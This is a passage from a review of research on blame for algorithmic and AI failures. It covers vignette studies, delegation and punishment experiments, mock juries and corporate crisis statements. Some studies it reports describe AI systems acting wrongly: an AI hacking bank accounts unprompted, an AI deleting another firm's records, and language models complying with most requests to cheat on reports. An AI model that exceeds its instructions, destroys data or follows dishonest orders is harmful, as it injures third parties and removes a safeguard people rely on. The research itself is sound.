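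In *Sorry, Siri*, a University of Texas article, Brooks reports Srinivasan's warning that a company takes a risk when it gives a program a name and a personality. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also recommend that companies publicise it when technology supervises an algorithm, because consumers then react less negatively to the algorithm's errors. When humans supervise it, Srinivasan told Brooks, "it may be wiser to not publicize it". A company that followed this advice would be hiding the people best placed to answer for the result.

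Bigman and colleagues got a more mixed result from 737 participants. One group read that SigmaEvalu8 was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes and preferences, while the other read that it was a tool for computing information. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that outrage didn't change because people saw more of a motive in the human-like system but were also more inclined to trust and forgive it.

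One team measured anger at the discrimination, and the other measured attitudes to a brand. Making a program seem human is therefore an unreliable way for a company to deflect blame, though Danaher expected manufacturers to be tempted to try it. People may blame the program more without blaming its owner any less.

### Ordinary mistakes

Many errors, unlike discrimination, don't invite suspicion about motives. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, told participants that either a person or an algorithm had wrongly refused a man named John a job or a mortgage. They analysed ratings on 1-to-5 scales from 709 people in Britain, Ireland and the United States.

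| | Human error | Algorithm error |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the error | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative feelings | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Accountability | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Wish to train the person or improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Wish to fire the person or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

Participants found the algorithm's mistake harder to accept than a person's and felt slightly worse about it, yet they blamed the algorithm less and held it less accountable. They also forgave it less, so the lower blame was not a sign of leniency. Renier and colleagues argue that people expect machines to be perfect but treat blame and forgiveness as responses to other people.

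The pattern was the same for jobs and mortgages, and for minor and serious losses to John. Participants also reacted the same way whether they were told that algorithms did the task better than people or equally well.

This complicates the idea of an outrage deficit. People are less angry at a program than at a person who might have acted from prejudice, because the program looks innocent by comparison. But where a person would only have made an honest mistake, people are somewhat more upset if a program makes it, because they expected the program to be right.

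The blame ratings concern the algorithm or the employee, and lower blame for an algorithm does not mean lower blame for the company that owns it. The only question about the company was whether people should keep using it, and the answers were almost identical (2.80 after an algorithm's error and 2.83 after a person's).

### People who take a machine's advice

Nissenbaum feared that people would use the computer as a scapegoat and overlook the humans behind it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested a version of this fear in two preregistered experiments, reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. In their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and may follow or reject the advice.

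The first experiment used two American samples, with 923 and 1,842 participants. Compared with a judge who decided alone, participants put slightly more blame on a judge who followed the algorithm (about 9 percent of the scale) and on one who rejected it (about 6 percent). In the second experiment, with 1,423 new participants, these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm's advice did not reduce blame for the judge any more than the probation officer's did. Participants blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge.

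Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected the job. They wanted the judge to rely more on personal judgment, and those who felt this more strongly assigned more blame. A common theme in their comments was that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the statistical method behind it can easily give misleading results. Participants who trusted experts most placed about a third more blame on a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice than did those who trusted experts least.

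*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a paper from MIT, reports contrasting results from experiments set in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare, in which the outcome suggested racial bias. Advice from an AI system lowered participants' ratings of the human decision-maker's responsibility about as much as advice from a person did.

Both teams found that an algorithm has roughly the same effect as a human adviser, but they disagree on whether either kind of adviser reduces blame. A likely reason is that nobody suspects the judge in the probation case of wanting a pedestrian to die, so the algorithm's advice doesn't clear him of a bad motive. But when a decision looks racist, advice from a person or an algorithm offers an innocent explanation.

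Decision-makers may still expect less blame if they follow an algorithm. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's (2023) study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that in borderline cases a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely. Albright suspects that judges expected people to put part of the blame on the recommendation if the decision went wrong. If Ozer and colleagues are right about the public, the judges were wrong to expect this.

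However, the wish to avoid blame does not always lead people to hand decisions over. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine managing software engineers and to predict the engineers' future performance. Some predictions would decide promotions and others dismissals, and participants could let an algorithm make them. Participants delegated in 25 percent of dismissal cases and 21 percent of promotion cases, a gap too small to count as evidence that people use machines to escape unpleasant responsibility.

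Watching the algorithm make predictions had a larger effect. Of the participants who had watched it, 15 percent used it, compared with 30 percent of those who had not. Those who had watched it had seen it make mistakes, although it was at least as accurate as they were. Maasland and Weißmüller measured delegation rather than blame, and no participant in their experiment faced an angry employee. A real manager who does face one has more to gain by saying that the software made the decision.

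### AI agents, users and teammates

In many stories the program only rates or recommends, but AI agents can also choose how to reach a goal, which changes whom people blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who tells an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking bank accounts, which the user never suggested. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants blamed the AI (78) more than the user (45).

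A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who chose the crime. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose the method, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the ratings. Participants seem to have blamed whoever they thought had freely decided to break the law.

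Participants blamed a person more than an AI for the same choice. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the person a blame rating of 94, about 20 points more than they had given the AI. This agrees with Bigman and colleagues, who report that people blame a person more than a machine for the same wrong. People blame an AI more than its user only if the user has done much less.

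Another version added the company that developed the AI. In one story, the developer's own tests had revealed that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not run the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both stories, and their ratings hardly differed. The public may therefore judge a company that avoids looking for a danger almost as harshly as one that finds it and says nothing. Mentioning the developer also lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the AI had chosen the method, but hardly changed those of the AI.

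This bears directly on the responsibility gap. People who accept that an AI acted on its own can still blame the company that made it, if they know what the company did. The user is the one blamed less when the scenario includes someone else.

People hold an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the employee's teammate is an AI than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in all. In the scenario, two teammates at a bank process loan applications, and an internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they can repay. One teammate is a person and the other is either a colleague or an AI system. Participants aren't told which of the two made the error.

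Participants gave the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the partner was an AI, whether they were judging a stranger or imagining themselves in the job. In the experiment on discriminatory lending that compared the two viewpoints, the stranger's rating rose from 55 to 64 and the participant's own from 45 to 56. Whether the mistake was a serious falsification or a filing error made little difference. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to choose, which accounted for part of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the experiments.

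These results support Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone and extend it, since the employee may also accept the blame. But most of the experiments used a slider with the employee at one end and the partner at the other, so any responsibility that participants didn't assign to the AI went to the employee. They couldn't assign any to the bank, which had paired the two and designed their work. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, naming the developer made people judge the user less severely, so naming the bank might also have led participants to blame the employee less.

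### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from rating different parties against different alternatives.

| Study | Who participants rated | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues | The discrimination, and sometimes the company | The same act by a person | Less outrage at the act, mixed results for the company |
| Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi | The brand | The same harm caused by a person | Less negative reactions |
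| Renier and colleagues | The decision-maker | The same error by a person | Less blame, but less acceptance |
| Ozer and colleagues | The judge | A judge deciding alone | No reduction in blame |
| Carro and Lagnado | The AI, its user and sometimes its developer | One another | More blame for whoever chose the crime |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The employee | An employee with a human partner | More responsibility |

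People blame a machine less than they would blame the person it replaced for the same action. This is fairly well established, but we can infer little from it about blame for the people who remain. A judge who makes the final decision keeps the blame, and an employee who works with an AI may get more of it. For companies, the findings range from a clear benefit to no benefit.

The other influence is how uncertain people are about intent. Automation helps a company most when people would otherwise have suspected prejudice, which is also when it matters most to find out whether they are right, and least when a person's mistake would have looked honest. This is still a hypothesis because it combines separate experiments that also differ in their questions and participants. Researchers could test it by varying both the apparent motive and whether a person or a machine made the decision in the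 same experiment.

Blame also depends on the setting. Carro and Lagnado report that Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed autonomous vehicles more than the humans involved, while Qiao and colleagues (2025) found roughly equal blame for people and AI in healthcare. A result about hiring software may therefore not apply to a social network's feed.

### Limits of invented cases

In the AeonTech story, an external audit has already established that SigmaEvalu8 caused the discrimination, and participants have no reason to doubt it. The person who wrote post B has no such audit, and neither do most people who complain about a real ranking or credit limit.

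Participants also give up nothing when they rate blame, and a change in blame may not alter what anyone does. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge, even in the experiment where blame rose slightly. Experiments with real penalties better show how much people will give up to punish someone.

Most participants were also onlookers and came from a few wealthy countries. Women may react differently from men to discrimination against women. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when a program discriminated than when a person did, while women were only slightly less outraged. Opinions may also have changed since 2019, when Bigman and colleagues presented an early version of their work. Chatbots were not yet in general use, and people who talk to an AI every day may be more likely to think it has motives.

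Finally, a neutral narrator tells almost all of these stories. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi considered what a brand should publicise after a failure, but in the other experiments no company explains itself. A real company that blames its algorithm benefits from being believed, and people who notice this may become angrier instead of more forgiving.

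## Experiments with real penalties and mock juries

Outside a questionnaire, blame usually leaves somebody worse off. A customer who wants to punish her bank has to move her account, and a juror who finds a victim partly at fault reduces the victim's compensation. Some researchers have therefore let participants take real money from the people they blame, or asked them to divide fault as a jury would.

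### A discount for delegating to a machine

For *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl brought 149 people to a laboratory at a German university in 2019. The main part of the experiment had four steps.

1. Participants had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles by choosing the pattern that came next in a series.
2. They then learned that they could delegate the task. About half could delegate to another participant. The rest could delegate to an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Everyone saw a chart of how often the possible delegates went wrong.
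3. Each participant chose whose answers would count. The computer picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and a third person received extra money only if the answer to it was right.
4. The third person could add up to 4 euros to the first participant's pay or take up to 4 euros away. She set an amount for every possible case before she knew which one had occurred.

| Result and available delegate | Average change in pay, own answers | Average change in pay, delegated |
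|---|---|---|
| Right answer, person | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Right answer, algorithm | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Wrong answer, person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Wrong answer, algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm received an average of 44 cents more than those who had relied on their own work. People who had delegated to another person received only 10 cents more, a difference that could be due to chance. Delegators also lost no credit when the answer was right. All the averages were positive, so punishment here mostly meant a smaller reward.

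Feier and colleagues showed that the 44-cent discount was probably more than zero (p = 0.041), but they did not test whether it was larger than the 10-cent discount for delegating to a person. Individual amounts varied by more than 2 euros around the averages, and the published figures suggest that chance could explain the difference between the two discounts.

Delegators did not seem to expect any leniency. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to another participant, a difference that could also be due to chance. With either kind of delegate, people mainly delegated when they thought they had made many mistakes. This was considerate, because it gave the third person a better chance of getting the money.

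These participants could punish only the delegator and were, if anything, more lenient when the delegator had used an algorithm, although Danaher expected people to look for somebody to punish when a machine does harm. Feier and colleagues fear that companies will learn to exploit this leniency. But the delegators had a better excuse than many companies would have. They had seen how often the algorithm failed, it performed about as well as a person, and they saved no money by using it. People may not be as lenient with a lender that uses a barely tested model to cut costs.

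### Paying to punish someone who took advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who made a decision themselves, in some cases after reading advice. Sixty people chose how to divide money with a climate charity. The selfish option gave them 100 points, worth 4 pounds, and the charity nothing. The generous option gave them 60 points and the charity 40. Before choosing, some read advice recommending one of the options, written by a person or by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

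Another 633 people, a representative American sample, then decided how much to punish each kind of choice. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20, and every point spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

| Before the selfish choice, the person had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from GPT-4 | 4.33 |
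| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from GPT-4 | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced the penalty by about a fifth, regardless of who had written it. This agrees with the MIT experiments on decisions that looked racist, but not with Ozer and colleagues' study, in which a judge who took bad advice got no less blame. People may expect more independence from a judge than from a stranger in an online experiment.

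The same participants also divided responsibility between the adviser and the person who chose. When the chooser had followed selfish advice, participants gave her 64 percent of the responsibility if the adviser was GPT-4 and 62 percent if the adviser was a person. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for employees with AI teammates. But participants did not pay more to punish the chooser when her adviser was GPT-4.

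Leib and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people may not care enough about a two-point difference to spend money on it. The questions also differed, because participants compared the adviser with the decision-maker when rating responsibility, but only the decision-maker could lose money. A small difference in rated responsibility therefore doesn't reliably predict how people will act on it.

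### Mock jurors and the AI's share of the fault

In many American negligence cases the jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge uses those percentages to work out who pays. An AI system cannot be a party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated what jurors do with the blame they would otherwise have given the AI.

Researchers recruited 199 Americans online and taught them a simplified legal test. Under the test, a party is at fault if it acted carelessly, the harm probably would not have happened without that carelessness, and the harm was foreseeable. Each participant judged two of four cases. In each case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

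- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shares the recordings. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition ignores the warning on an AI system's diet plan and also fasts, as the friend who gave him the plan suggested.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trains the system on it, other users extract passages, and the publisher cancels the book.
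- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up his website, and it deletes another business's records from the server they share.

Participants then assigned fault in three phases. They first divided it among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. Next, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and they divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned how courts turn fault into compensation and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

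In the first phase, about 36 percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in 40 percent of answers about the manuscript and 37 percent about the lost data, but only 16 percent about the kidnapping and 10 percent about the diet, where nothing showed that the company had caused the harm. How much of a mind participants saw in everyday AI systems had little or no connection with whether they blamed the AI in the story.

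One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the lost data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is a nearly pure case of misattribution, because participants had read that the company could easily have made the system ask for consent before deleting files. Jurors can evidently reach this conclusion on their own, even where a statute such as California's stops a company from arguing that its AI acted alone. Another participant also blamed the AI but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

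### What happens to US$100,000

When participants gave a second verdict without the AI as an option, they had to reassign its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when some of that share goes to the victim or the user. They illustrate this with three participants who began with the same verdict on the leaked manuscript: 10 percent for the author, 40 for the company, 35 for the editor and 15 for the AI. The table also shows how their second verdicts would divide the author's $100,000 loss if the court deducts his share of the fault and each defendant owes only its own share.

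| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's fault | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company's fault | 55% | 47% | 30% |
| Editor's fault | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| Author can recover | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Author receives if the editor has no money | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |

Participant 1 gave the AI's whole share to the company, so none of it went to the author or the editor. Participant 2 divided the AI's share among the company, the author and the editor in proportion to their existing shares. Participant 3 went further and shifted some of the company's fault to the author and the editor. The author would pay $15,000 more under the third verdict than under the first if everybody can pay, and $25,000 more if the editor cannot.

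Whether Participant 2's answer counts as leakage depends on the measure. If the company should take over the AI's whole share of the blame, as an employer answers for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. If jurors may scale up the remaining shares instead, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent.

The lower figure is better evidence that people turned against the victim or the user, because scaling up the shares of fault may be only arithmetic. It represents about 7 percent of all answers, since most participants had not blamed the AI to begin with. No comparison group divided the fault twice among the same parties, so some of the changes may simply be second thoughts. Other participants moved fault towards the company. One explained that if a machine cannot answer for its actions, "its creator should bear the burden".

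Small shifts in fault matter much more under some rules. A few American states still apply contributory negligence, which denies a victim any compensation if he was even slightly at fault. A juror who had found the victim blameless and then moved one percentage point of fault from the AI to him would reduce his award from $100,000 to nothing. Other states make a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault also liable for the other defendant's share. Under that rule, if the editor had no money, the author would receive $90,000 from the company on Participant 1's verdict but $47,000 on Participant 2's.

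Jurors who know about such thresholds might adjust the fault they assign to get the victim paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the last phase and found that few did. Among participants who had learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only gradual rules. Across all the rules, participants who knew about a threshold were about 4 percentage points more likely to give a verdict on the victim's side of it, with a margin of error from almost zero to nearly 8 points.

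Those who moved a fault percentage across a legal threshold and explained why did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, under a rule that denies compensation at 50, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 percent by assuming that it had told the editor his upload would be safe, which the story did not say. Real juries may move fault across a threshold more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 percent in states where the victim would then receive nothing. However, those states may differ in other ways.

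To limit the damage from leakage, the researchers propose letting victims collect the full award from any company or user that handled generative AI carelessly. If the editor had no money, the author would then collect $75,000 instead of $30,000 on Participant 3's verdict. He would still lose $15,000 because Participant 3 moved fault to him.

### Doctors who follow an AI's advice

Jurors may also have to decide whether someone was right to trust a machine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented a malpractice case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the case, a woman with ovarian cancer got worse after chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's AI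 system and either accepted or rejected its recommended dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give this dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Give a different dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Give this dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
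| Nonstandard | Give the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

American participants judged the doctor more favorably if the AI had recommended the dose, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. The pattern was less consistent in Germany, where the AI's support clearly affected doctors' judgments only for the nonstandard dose and other adults' judgments only for the standard one. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which presented the same case to 2,000 people.

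An AI's approval can therefore protect a doctor, and ignoring its advice can count against her. These ratings measure only whether she acted reasonably. They do not show how much a jury would award or how much people would blame the hospital, which had chosen the system and made it part of routine care.

### Using a machine to avoid responsibility

Feier and colleagues' participants did not use the algorithm to avoid blame, but they had little wrongdoing to hide. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people a reason to cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned the number reported for each, in cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it.

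| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling the lie out. With a dial, they don't have to tell the program to report a two as a six, as they would when writing a rule. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so it was easy to be classed as dishonest, but the pattern held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

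A company that sets a ranking system to maximise clicks is in a similar position to someone turning the dial in the experiment. The results suggest that being in this position can make people more willing to accept conduct they would avoid in person, even before anyone else has blamed them.

How vague an instruction is seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a later experiment on paying tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83 percent of their income and people to declare 85 percent. Machines and people differed more in how often they complied. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while four language models, now several generations old, carried out about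 60 to 95 percent. An employee may refuse a dishonest order, so a company that replaces her with a compliant machine loses a safeguard.

A human adviser may be more useful than an AI as someone to blame. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast sales of walking aids. A marketing expert or an AI gave them a poor forecast, which they could correct. Managers whose own forecast was more than 10 percent off had to justify it in writing, but in some groups those who had left the advice unchanged were exempt because they could blame the adviser.

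Managers changed the human expert's forecast by 5.1 percent on average when they could not blame the expert and by 2.8 percent when they could. They seem to have accepted a worse forecast in order to have someone to blame. They did not do this with the AI, whose forecast they changed by 5.2 percent when they could not blame it and by 6.0 percent when they could. Aschauer and colleagues suspect that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily. The experiment's rules protected managers equally whichever adviser they had, so they would have brought this expectation from work. But the groups who could blame their adviser had only 23 and 33 members, and the evidence that managers treated the two advisers differently falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

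Some people seem to feel less responsible for a decision when they involve an AI, even if their boss would still hold them responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had participants divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code, although this made the experiment take longer. Many believed that the AI could take on moral responsibility. Those who delegated to it acted more in their own interest and felt less moral discomfort.

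### From small payments to companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. The German students' penalties could not exceed 4 euros, the die rolls paid at most 60 cents, and the managers risked having to write 200 characters. A bank that faces a large fine has much more reason to look for an excuse, and it can hire people to find one. A company that blames its software for one failure can also see how customers react before the next, whereas Feier and colleagues' participants made only one decision and never found out that they might be treated more leniently if they used a machine.

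Small payments could make people seem harsher or more forgiving than they are, and it is hard to tell which. Leib and colleagues note that participants may punish less because punishing costs them money, or more because they never have to face the person they punish. About a quarter of their participants spent no points on punishment.

Most of the targets that participants could punish were also individuals rather than companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans (2000), who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people. They also cite a survey by Lima and colleagues (2023), in which people expected the developers of a harmful machine to pay more than its users. Using an algorithm may therefore reduce a student's punishment more than a company's.

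The mock-jury study does include a company, but its jurors were an unusual group. All had at least a bachelor's degree and long experience of online studies. Almost a third of the people who opened the survey quit, many perhaps during the opening test of arithmetic and legal concepts. The rest read one paragraph per case and decided alone. In a trial, the victim's lawyer would have days to show how the company had configured its system, and the company's lawyer would point to the user's mistakes. Real verdict forms do not list the AI, so nobody can check how much of its share of responsibility jurors have already shifted to others.

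## How companies and the press describe failures

In most of these experiments, a researcher told participants what had gone wrong and who or what had caused it. After a real failure, people usually learn this from a company spokesperson or a reporter, and the company benefits if they believe a flattering account. Blaming an algorithm could help the company, because consumers in the brand experiments reacted less negatively when an algorithm had caused the harm.

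### What companies say after a failure

Several groups compile public databases of AI failures, mainly from news reports. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in one of these databases. Whoever was responsible, usually a company, made a public statement in 541 cases (51 percent). Far fewer cases led to a change in the system's design (112) or to compensation (65). Some companies promised to do better and others blamed someone else. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, it published the car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

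Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found far fewer responses among 962 incidents in another database, because they counted only official statements that the developer or deployer had volunteered. The database's editors had labelled 163 news reports as responses, but only five contained such a statement. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

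Other companies commented only when a journalist or regulator asked, and they often blamed their users or another company. A program for detecting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer replied that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice". When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of running AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had promised that humans wrote them.

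Outright denial seems to be rare in news reports. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three databases and labelled every response they found. Only 288 of about 24,000 labels were for denial or avoidance. But they used that label only when a company openly rejected responsibility, denied the harm, refused to act, or stayed silent about a harm it knew of. A company that admits an error, calls it a glitch and fixes it would not normally count. None of these three teams counted how often companies blamed the machine itself.

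### Apologies, excuses and denials

Public relations researchers often rely on a theory by Timothy Coombs, who divides a company's possible responses into three groups. The company can deny the problem or blame a scapegoat, play it down with an excuse, or try to rebuild trust by apologising and compensating people. The right choice depends on how responsible people already think the company is. Coombs classes technical errors as accidents, so a company that calls its failure a glitch is asking people to treat it as an accident. Choi (2024) objects in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* that many AI failures do not fit this class. A model trained on biased data can discriminate even when the software works as its engineers built it.

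In *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 real AI failures, what the companies said about them and how the media reacted. Several standard responses seemed to help, while others tended to fail. They also noticed a newer strategy they call "mirroring", in which a company blames the failure on the public's misuse of the technology. This strategy takes advantage of people's uncertainty about who is accountable for AI.

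The 23 cases are weak evidence of whether a response works, because companies choose their response to suit the failure. A company with a minor problem may apologise readily and then get mild coverage it would have got without the apology. Vignette experiments avoid this problem.

In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) tested mirroring on 586 Americans. Participants read a news story that blamed a chatbot failure at an invented airline on the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers, depending on the version. The airline then blamed its customers, either coldly or with some sympathy, and participants rated its reputation from 1 to 7.

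| Whom the news story blamed | Reputation after a cold reply | Reputation after a sympathetic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.96 | 4.28 |
| The airline, the chatbot or its developer | 3.46 | 4.29 |

Sympathy helped most when the airline contradicted the press. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that mirroring with empathy can greatly reduce the damage to a company's reputation. However, the airline blamed its customers in every version, so the experiment shows only that blaming them with sympathy works better than blaming them without it. No group read an apology, and every group saw a reply.

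Choi compared different kinds of response to an AI failure at an invented company called Hexxa. Each of 532 participants read a version in which Hexxa denied responsibility, made an excuse or apologised, and expressed a lot of concern for the people affected, a little or none. Apologising helped Hexxa's reputation and its relationship with the public more than denying responsibility or making an excuse. But the type of response often had no clear direct effect on the outcomes, and expressing a lot of concern improved all three responses. With nine groups of about 59 people each, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences.

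A company can also program its chatbot to apologise. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of experiments on such apologies, reports that people usually regain more trust in a chatbot or robot if its message accepts the blame than if it blames something else. Kim and Song found the opposite for agents that seemed like machines rather than people. One suggested reason for the mixed results is that people want an apology to match what they think caused the error. People may disagree about the cause, however. Many participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) thought that the code, the programmers or the company might be responsible for a chatbot's mistake. A chatbot's "my mistake" could therefore restore trust without identifying which of these was at fault.

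### "Technical glitch" and "internal error"

Social media companies often have to explain mistaken removals, and their wording varies. In 2016 Facebook took down a meme criticising Brock Turner, a Stanford student convicted of sexual assault. It apologised and said that its team handled millions of reports a week and "we sometimes get things wrong". The same year, a police officer in Minnesota shot Philando Castile during a traffic stop, and Castile's girlfriend broadcast the aftermath live on Facebook. The video disappeared for about an hour. Facebook apologised again, but this time it said that the video "was down due to a technical glitch".

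Gizmodo's *Facebook Blames Removal of Fatal Philando Castile Shooting Video* compared Facebook's statements about a meme and about the video. Facebook said that people had reviewed the meme and made a mistake, but not which rule they had misapplied. It didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the video. Gizmodo asked Facebook for clarification and got no answer.

BuzzFeed News listed three things the word "glitch" might have meant: users reported the video and a moderator or a program acted on their reports, Facebook's own software flagged it, or an unrelated fault removed it. In the first two cases, the moderation system would have handled violent footage roughly as Facebook intended, and the company would have needed to defend its policy. BuzzFeed News considered an unrelated fault highly unlikely at such a sophisticated company, but sophisticated companies have such faults too.

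Facebook had been a little more specific that April, when groups supporting Bernie Sanders, then a presidential candidate, briefly disappeared. It said "one of our automated policies was applied incorrectly". Users could infer that a rule was involved, but not which rule or whether a person had triggered it.

Instagram, which Facebook owned, gave a fuller explanation in May 2021. Hasan (2021), in *Double Check*, reports that activists in several countries found that their posts had disappeared, including posts about the Palestinian neighbourhood of Sheikh Jarrah in East Jerusalem, protests in Colombia, and indigenous people in the United States and Canada. Facebook said that an automated update had hidden posts that users re-shared in their Stories, and that the bug "wasn't related to the content itself". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the bug had affected millions of posts.

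This explanation is easier to check because it implies that re-shared holiday photos vanished as often as re-shared protest posts. It also fits what the activists saw. People who campaign online re-share a lot, so a bug unrelated to content could still have affected them most. But in the statements Hasan quotes, the company did not explain why it missed the bug before releasing the update, or publish figures for comparing political posts with others.

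Critics did not trust the explanation, partly because of other incidents. Facebook had recently hidden posts with #ResignModi, a hashtag criticising India's prime minister, for about three hours. It said this was a mistake and not a request from the Indian government, but it did not say what caused the mistake. Divij Joshi, a lawyer who studies technology, told Hasan that many such cases are matters of "governance and policy" rather than glitches. Another researcher, Smriti Bashira, objected that companies talk about glitches "as though the algorithm has an agency", and said that preventing glitches is the company's job.

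Pinterest's explanation in May 2025 was vaguer than Instagram's. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Pinterest attributed the deactivation of many accounts to an internal error. That could mean a moderator's mistake, a badly chosen threshold or a broken program. Users who had lost their accounts could tell that Pinterest did not blame them, but not what had gone wrong or whether it might happen again.

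### xAI's explanations for Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. It follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that xAI gives it before any user's question. In 2025 xAI and its staff offered several explanations for what Grok posted.

| Date | Problem | Explanation |
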